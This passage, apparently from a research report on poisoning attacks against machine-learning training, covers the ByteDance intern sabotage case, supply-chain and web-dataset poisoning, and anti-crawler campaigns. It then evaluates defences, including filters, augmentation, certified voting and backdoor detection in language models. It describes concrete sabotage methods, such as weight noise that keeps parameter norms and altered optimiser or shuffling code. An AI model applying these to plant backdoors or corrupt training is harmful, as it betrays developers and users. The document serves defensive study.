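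ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercialisation technology team, in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack the training of a research project, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance says this did not affect its official projects or the rest of its business (TechNode, 2024).

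The case became public through social media posts in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the posts described an intern who had in effect planted a virus in the company's training system, allegedly causing up to $10 million in damage. According to other rumours, more than 8,000 graphics processors were affected. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with training but called these figures seriously exaggerated. Some news reports are also misleading about the target. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, but the two projects that Tian's former colleagues name generate images and video.

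ByteDance sued Tian in a Beijing district court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, 2024). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

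The text of the ruling isn't public, but Bloomberg has seen a copy. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report in 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Tian must also forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus the company's legal costs, so it's unclear whether the wages are a separate penalty. Either way, a breach of contract doesn't establish which files he changed or what happened to any model.

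The parties' accounts differ on almost every detail.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project's training | One other intern's programs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program that froze or stopped the other intern's jobs | Altered training software and model weights, and stopped processes |
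| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | To stop the other intern from taking colleagues' computing time | Short of computing power for his own project |

In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted wrongdoing but rejected the word "poisoning". If his account is complete, he is right, because stopping a job wastes computing time but doesn't change what the model learns from the steps it completes.

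### What the former colleagues allege

Within hours of the podcast, former colleagues published a long statement with code excerpts on GitHub. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a comparison of the accounts, counts five named supporters, including two joint first authors of the Goku paper and the first author of LlamaGen. The allegations are much more specific than ByteDance's, but no court is known to have confirmed them.

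The earliest allegation concerns LlamaGen, an image generator that used a separate language model, T5, to turn written prompts into numbers. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to T5's parameters and then scaled them back to their original overall size. A simple check of that size would miss the change. For example, a pair of parameters $(3,4)$ has length 5. Adding noise of $(5,2)$ gives $(8,6)$, which has length 10, and halving that gives $(4,3)$, which has length 5 again even though the parameters are different. LlamaGen trained badly until its developers downloaded a fresh copy of T5, and at the time nobody suspected sabotage.

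The colleagues say the main target later became Goku, a video generator, and that Tian altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) describes an alleged change to the optimiser that moved the model towards larger errors, which amounts to adding the gradient step instead of subtracting it.

Another alleged change affected how the cluster shuffled its data. Normally, all the processes in a training job start from the same random seed, so they produce the same shuffled list and each takes a different part of it. The altered code used the current time in nanoseconds as the seed, which gave each process its own list. With $k$ processes, the chance that none of them picks a particular example in an epoch is then

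$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{k},$$

or about 37% when $k$ is large, while other examples appear several times. This is much milder than the malicious orders that Shumailov and colleagues tested, because every example is still equally likely to appear and the gradient is still right on average. The greater harm was probably to the investigation, since nobody could repeat a failed run exactly.

虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an opinion article critical of Tian, lists two more. One doubled every gradient while the logs showed normal values. With plain gradient descent, this doubles the length of each step. It would have very little effect with Adam-type optimisers, because they divide each gradient by its recent typical size. Colleagues say the files they found in Tian's directory included one called "raw_adamw.py". If Goku used AdamW, the doubling can't explain much of the trouble.

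The other occasionally made a process act as if it didn't belong to the group when the machines exchanged data, which froze the whole job. The alleged odds ranged from 1 in $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) to 1 in $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million). In a job with 1,000 processes that each communicate once per training step, even the lowest odds would cause a failure about every 2,100 steps.

Faults like these are hard to tell from ordinary breakdowns. The same article cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The colleagues say Goku's training at first stopped every day or two and later could barely run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. The colleagues also allege that Tian sat in on the troubleshooting meetings and changed his code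 in response, a claim that had already circulated anonymously in 2024.

They say they found the altered shuffling code on 30 July, and that the machine's login records showed only its owner and Tian. The next day, a colleague found the other files in his directory.

Tian's admission and the ruling make it fairly certain that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's training jobs. The evidence for code poisoning is weaker. It comes from named people with direct knowledge, but their own work suffered, and outsiders can't inspect the original machines. The strongest evidence that a model was changed is from LlamaGen, where replacing the altered T5 reportedly solved the problem, but 字母榜 gives no accuracy figures from before and after. For Goku, the alleged result was months of failed runs. Neither the company nor the colleagues describe a trigger or a targeted attack, so even if the worst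 account is true, this was an availability attack.

### Compromised software packages

An outsider can get similar access by tampering with a package that developers install. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and gave it the same name as a PyTorch component, torchtriton. For several days, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the malicious package instead. It collected information about their computers and copied files, including the keys they used to log in to other machines. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images.

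The maintainers' accounts describe stolen files in the first incident and stolen computing power in the second, not altered training. But both attackers ran their own code on machine-learning developers' computers, which is also what someone would need to do to plant a blind backdoor through the loss function. Theft is easier to notice than a backdoor, because a miner keeps the processor busy and stolen files have to leave over the network, whereas a model with a backdoor passes its owner's usual accuracy tests. Known incidents therefore probably overstate how common theft is relative to changes to models.

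### Web datasets

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 in 2022. They also bought some expired domains listed in such datasets and recorded the requests that arrived, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets. Their servers answered every request with an error message instead of an altered picture, so the test didn't poison any models. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into the saved copies of about 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, but they didn't make any such edits.

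They warned the datasets' maintainers, several of whom published a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A downloader who checks the hashes can reject a replaced picture. The check also rejects pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons, and it doesn't help if a picture was already poisoned when the maintainers calculated its hash.

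Developers of language models mostly train on saved copies of web pages, not lists of web addresses, so poisoned text has to be online when the crawler visits. Buying a domain afterwards achieves nothing. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their experiments, so the price of poisoning a given percentage of a dataset is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

### Campaigns against AI crawlers

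Some people now try to poison training data openly. In January 2026, the technology news site The Register described Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners faulty code and text to pass on to AI companies' crawlers. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. One of them said five people were involved, some of whom worked for large American AI companies. News reports in August 2026 described online groups with similar aims.

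The 250-document result encouraged the organisers, but it doesn't apply well to their plan. Those documents planted a backdoor, whereas a model trained on faulty code without a trigger also learns from all the correct code in the dataset, so the faulty code's share of the data matters more. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even 0.01% would be 1.5 billion tokens, or nearly 900,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Poisoned code for one obscure programming library might have more effect, because the dataset would contain less correct code for that library.

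Artists have used Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns to link a word to the wrong subject, such as "dog" to cats. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a generator's output for a single prompt. People reportedly downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days.

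Downloads and crawler visits don't prove that a company's model has changed. A crawler may collect a page that a filter later discards. To measure the damage, someone would have to find the poison in the final dataset and compare models trained with and without it, and usually only the developer has the data to do that.

### False answers from AI search

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. A false page can then produce a false answer without changing the model's parameters. People sometimes mistake such an answer for evidence of poisoned training.

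In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up article on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. That is far too soon for a developer to have collected the page, trained a new model on it and released the model.

With political propaganda, it is harder to tell whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a live search, because the claim may have been online for years. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. Several also cited the network's articles, which suggests that those answers came from a live search.

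Asking the same model again with web search switched off helps show whether a false claim came from search results or training. If the claim disappears, the search results were probably responsible. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but that doesn't show that anyone planted it, because models also learn false claims that people repeat in good faith.

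## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

Developers can inspect the training data, the training run, the finished model and the code, which outside investigators usually can't. Most published defences check only one of these, so they miss attacks that enter elsewhere. For example, a filter that examines every stored image won't detect an altered loss function.

### Filtering the data

Many filters look for images that produce unusual features in a network's last layers. Activation clustering splits each class's images into two groups by their features and discards the smaller group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the 15% of examples furthest along it.

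Other filters track the loss. Anti-backdoor learning flags examples whose loss is low after a few epochs, because a trigger is often easier to learn than an animal's shape. The method misses poison that the network learns slowly.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* that researchers usually test defences against one attack at a time, although a dataset scraped from the web may contain poison from several attackers. They planted up to seven backdoors in the same network, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacks were sometimes more effective together. For example, a single-pixel trigger that failed on its own with traffic signs worked over 90% of the time alongside the others.

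Their defence, BaDLoss, records the loss of every example over the early epochs as a trajectory $s_i$. It compares this with the trajectories of 250 images that people have verified as clean, and computes

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{g}\ln\|s_i-g\|_2,$$

where $g$ runs over the 50 nearest verified trajectories. The defender discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

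Suppose a typical clean image has losses of 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5 over three epochs. An image with an obvious trigger might have losses of 2.3, 0.1 and 0, and one with a confusing label might have 2.3, 2.2 and 1.5. Their distances from the clean image's losses are about 1.2 and 1.4, so both stand out, whereas a filter for low losses would catch only the image with the trigger.

The table gives the average attack success rate when all the backdoors were present at once. Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

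| Dataset | Average of eight other defences (%) | BaDLoss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.44 | 7.98 |
| Traffic signs | 74.83 | 10.29 |
| Imagenette | 41.74 | 19.17 |

On the full ImageNet, BaDLoss lowered the attacks' average success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%. However, at least four fifths of the images it discarded from CIFAR-10 were clean, since only about 8% of the dataset was poisoned. In tests with one attack at a time, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. Alex and colleagues warn that the filter may remove too many examples of rare classes, and that an attacker could try to make poisoned images whose losses resemble those of clean ones.

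A filter can discard far less if the defender already has a few confirmed examples of the poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each remaining image $i$ is to each verified image $j$. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

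$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. If $\tau=10$ and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images, the result is 0.67. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

The SAGE filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in tests against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and it removed less than 2% of the dataset. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. EPIC, an older filter, also reduced the success rate to 5% in one of these tests, but it removed about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. SAGE took four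 minutes to check 50,000 images.

Accuracy in the gradient-matching tests fell from about 95% to 90%, but the filtering is probably not the main reason. Accuracy fell just as far with another filter that removed fewer than 250 images, so the filtered networks may have trained under different settings from the unfiltered ones.

SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoors, lowering their success rates from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On three of the four, only one other filter lowered the rate further, but networks trained on data that filter had processed were 46% to 55% accurate.

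Finding the two confirmed poisons is harder. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake has to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with correct labels. An inspector with that miss rate would have to check more than 1,400 images and would pass some poisoned ones as clean. Han and colleagues didn't test how such mistakes affect SAGE, or how it performs against poison designed to evade it.

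### Changing how the network trains

Some defences leave the poison in the dataset and try to make it less effective. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested several kinds of augmentation. Mixup blends two random training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

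With $\lambda=0.7$, the network might train on an image that is 70% dog and 30% truck, with a label in the same proportions. This encourages its output to change gradually from one image to another. A targeted attack instead needs an abrupt change, with wrong answers in a small region around one photograph. CutMix pastes part of one image onto another, which can cut a trigger in two. Cutout blanks out a rectangle, and MaxUp makes several augmented versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

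In one backdoor test, every training image of the target class had a small patch. CutMix lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. Mixup had no effect. When only a tenth of those images had the patch, the success rate was 57% without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

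The next table shows how defences perform against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attacker knows which defence the victim uses and prepares the poison accordingly. DP-SGD is differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients.

| Defence | Success, ordinary attacker (%) | Success, adaptive attacker (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
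| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1 | 40 | 81.62 |

The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off holds only for the weaker defences. MaxUp with cutout resisted the adaptive attacker best, but it lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Each success rate is an average over only 20 runs.

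Borgnia and colleagues ran their tests on poisoned data, not on malicious augmentation code. A normal transform that runs after a malicious one may not undo it. After CutMix, every piece of a rotated or colour-inverted image still contains the trigger. The AugMix backdoor leaves even less to remove, because the normal routine could have produced the same images. Further random transforms might disrupt the careful match between gradients, but this needs testing.

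Many training defences require major changes to the software, and some need much more computation. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists one that makes training 3 to 12 times slower and another that needs 1,000 models. It proposes adjusting settings that developers already tune, such as the learning rate and batch size, because these strongly affect how easily a network learns a backdoor.

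The developer adds a harmless test backdoor to a copy of the data. Its trigger covers 5% to 10% of each input, which makes the backdoor easier to learn than any realistic one. The developer then trains with different shares of poisoned data and finds the resistance point, the smallest share at which the backdoor's success rate rises sharply. A real attacker, with a less conspicuous trigger, should need to poison at least that share. The developer then uses an ordinary automated search to find settings that give both high accuracy and a high resistance point.

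With the settings it found, several kinds of backdoor needed three to five times as much poisoned data, and accuracy fell slightly. This helps against an attacker who has to create a fake account for every few poisoned images, but less against a supplier who provides a tenth of the dataset. The method assumes that the training software is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover code poisoning.

Adversarial training, the other defence of this kind, works mainly against the invisible noise that spoils whole datasets.

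### Guarantees from splitting and voting

Experiments can only show that a defence stopped the attacks tested against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a particular prediction.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof by splitting the training data into $k$ separate parts and training one network on each. A fixed formula assigns every example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part. The networks then vote on each test image. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is safe against

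$$\rho=\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. When $n_1-n_2$ is even, the rule for breaking ties can reduce this by one.

Suppose 25 networks vote, with 17 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". Each poisoned example can corrupt at most one network, so it can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog". After five such changes "cat" still wins 12 to 11, but after six "dog" wins 12 to 11, so the guarantee covers five changes. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so the guarantee covers only two altered images.

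On MNIST, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against more than 500 additions or deletions. The figure was 20 for a set of German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10. Gradient matching altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, far more than the guarantee covers, so the proof doesn't rule out an attack of that size, though it might still fail. Guarantees are larger when the attacker can only change labels, because every network can then learn from all the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were safe against more than 300 changed labels.

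*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on clean data. The guarantee covers attacks that reorder the training data too, because Levine and Feizi sort each part of the data and fix the random seed before training. This protection against reordering fails if the attacker controls the sorting code.

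The main drawback is that each network learns from only a small part of the data, so splitting the data into more parts makes each network weaker. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by giving each piece of data to several networks. Voting is also a poor fit for language models, because every answer would require running many models, and two models rarely write exactly the same text.

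### Exact answers for tiny models

A voting certificate can be much too cautious, since it assumes that one bad example completely controls the network that trains on it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead calculate the worst attack exactly:

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal T(D)} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal T(D)$ is the set of all datasets the attacker could make from the original $D$, $M$ is the whole training procedure, and $J$ measures the harm, for example by counting errors on test examples.

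They write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each training example, one unknown is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. Equations reproduce every training update and the final test. A solver then searches for attacks, each of which shows that at least that much harm is possible. It also solves a simplified version of the problem, which gives a level of harm that no attack can exceed. If the most harmful attack found so far causes 9 errors and the upper limit is 12, the developer can already rely on the limit of 12. If the two numbers meet, the solver has proved that no attack is more harmful than the one it found.

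The proof applies to one set of starting parameters and one data order, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the order. The experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. Given an hour on a set of 100 points, the solver could prove which attack was worst only if the attacker could change fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid upper limit.

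The number of possible attacks grows very quickly. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. For a neural network, the program also needs a yes-or-no unknown for each ReLU unit, for each example, every time the network trains on it. A small network with 1,000 ReLU units would need 50 million of these unknowns for one epoch of CIFAR-10. The method is therefore more useful for checking how loose the faster certificates are than for protecting a real system.

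### Inspecting and repairing the finished model

Neural Cleanse, an older detector, searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign every image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it flags a possible backdoor. In tests on traffic signs with one attack at a time, it lowered the attacks' average success rate to 9.72%, compared with 32.70% for BaDLoss. But if many classes have backdoors, none of their patches is unusually small compared with the others, which may be why Neural Cleanse failed in the tests with several attacks.

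Fine-tuning on clean data, pruning and similar methods try to remove a backdoor without necessarily finding its trigger. Researchers usually report how much accuracy a poisoned network loses when they apply these methods. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also applied eight defences to networks that were nearly identical to the poisoned ones but had trained on ten poisoned images or fewer, too few to plant a backdoor. Seven of the defences lowered the accuracy of these networks, by 0.13 percentage points for fine-tuning and up to 5.70 for a method called I-BAU. The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, ruined them. A developer who uses such a defence as a precaution loses this accuracy even if nobody has attacked the network.

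Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench, a popular collection of tests. The learning rate is normally lowered during training, but under the settings for three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks it never was. The resulting networks were less accurate than they should have been, so defences that fine-tuned them raised their accuracy and looked harmless or even beneficial. When Xu and colleagues corrected this setting for one attack, three such defences went from raising the accuracy of healthy networks by an average of 1.84 points to lowering it by 0.78.

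### What works for language models?

Filters for text have had little success so far. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, all of them ordinary-looking maths questions and answers. Most versions of three anomaly detectors found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example and flagging nothing else.

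Several recent methods inspect the model instead. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as obeying harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

A simple search worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups. Methods that use gradients to construct a suspicious phrase never found the trigger, only phrases that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

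False alarms were also a serious problem for the simple search. In one backdoored model, a typical non-trigger token caused harmful answers 53% of the time. In another, 97% of random tokens changed the model's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's top rank was no evidence that the search worked. Also measuring how strongly each token suppresses the model's usual behaviour removed most of the false triggers.

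The test was also easier than a real search because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. A real trigger could be a phrase or a topic, and no list could include every possibility. Even the single-token search requires about 3.6 million model responses for each behaviour.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, works without a list by having the model generate text, which may include memorised poison, and searching that text for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, but it may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether memorised poison does appear in generated text when the trigger is of this kind,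 in this case an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

A developer who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two to look for a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how the parameters had changed. In a small test on each of two models, it flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. In another experiment, it missed seven backdoored updates and raised 12 false alarms. Five of the seven missed updates used only 4% poisoned data, and their summaries contained little evidence of the backdoor.

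Other detectors check each prompt while the model is in use, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents one such detector, UNMASK, for models that fill in a text's words over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. On unpoisoned models, it wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts. At these rates, a service that received a million prompts a day, ten of them containing a trigger, would get at least 52,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

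### Checking the code

Researchers have done much less work on defences against code poisoning. The obvious step is to read the augmentation and loss code before using it, looking for transforms that need the label, changes to labels, and calculations that the method's description doesn't explain. The studies of these attacks didn't measure how often reviewers would find them. Heavy computation isn't a reliable sign of an attack. Rance and colleagues note that some legitimate methods, such as AutoAugment, also run an optimisation.

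Automatic tests could check the value of the loss as well as its shape. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss should be $-\ln 0.5\approx0.69$. If altered code gave this loss a weight of 0.8 and added a backdoor loss of 4 with a weight of 0.2, it would return $0.8\cdot0.69+0.2\cdot4\approx1.35$. A test that compared this value with a separate, trusted calculation would detect the difference.

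One check before training is not enough, because altered code can stay inactive until later in the run, as in the blind attack on ImageNet. If the code alters 10% of the batches, 50 checks at random times during training have a 99.5% chance of including at least one altered batch. This kind of test is still a proposal.

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models", which introduced the blind attack, also describes a prototype of a more thorough check. An expert records and signs the computational graph, the complete list of calculations that lead to the loss, and the training program compares its own graph with the signed copy at every step. The paper shows that the graphs of a normal and a backdoored ResNet-18 differ, but gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. The method also wouldn't detect malicious augmentation, which changes the images before these calculations begin.

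Protecting the data order requires proof that the batches were random. A developer could fix the dataset, take a random seed from a source that nobody controls, and log the batches that the network received. An auditor could then repeat the shuffle and compare the result with the log. This method is untested against attacks on data order. Looking for strange batches would expose the crudest attacks, since the chance that 32 random CIFAR-10 images all belong to one class is about 1 in $10^{31}$. It would be much less useful against the data-ordering backdoor, because each of its malicious batches is chosen from 300 random draws.

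Independent retraining, which Jia and colleagues tested on altered data, can expose a dishonest provider if another one is honest. It can't reveal poison already in the dataset, or an altered library that every provider has installed, because all the copies would contain the same backdoor.

The table shows where each defence applies. "Proposed" means that it should work in principle but lacks a published test in the studies above.

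| Defence | Stored data | Augmentation code | Data order | Loss code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the dataset | Tested, good against some attacks, weak on text | No | No | No |
| Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp | Tested, partial protection | Untested, unlikely to remove whole-image triggers | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Tested, good against most invisible noise | Untested | Untested | Untested |
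| *Mithridates* settings | Tested, attacker needs 3 to 5 times more poison | No | No | No |
| Splitting and voting | Proved for small attacks | No | Proved if the sorting code is honest | No |
| Exact certification | Proved for tiny linear models | No | No | No |
| Inspecting or repairing the model | Tested, mixed results | Tested, one method removed a rotation backdoor | Untested | Tested, the blind attack evaded several detectors |
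| Code review | No | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Checking loss values | No | No | No | Proposed |
| Signed computational graph | No | No | No | Prototype |
| Verifiable random sampling | No | No | Proposed | No |
| Independent retraining | Tested, only if one provider altered the data | Proposed, if the providers use different code | Proposed, may miss subtle changes | Proposed, if the providers use different code |
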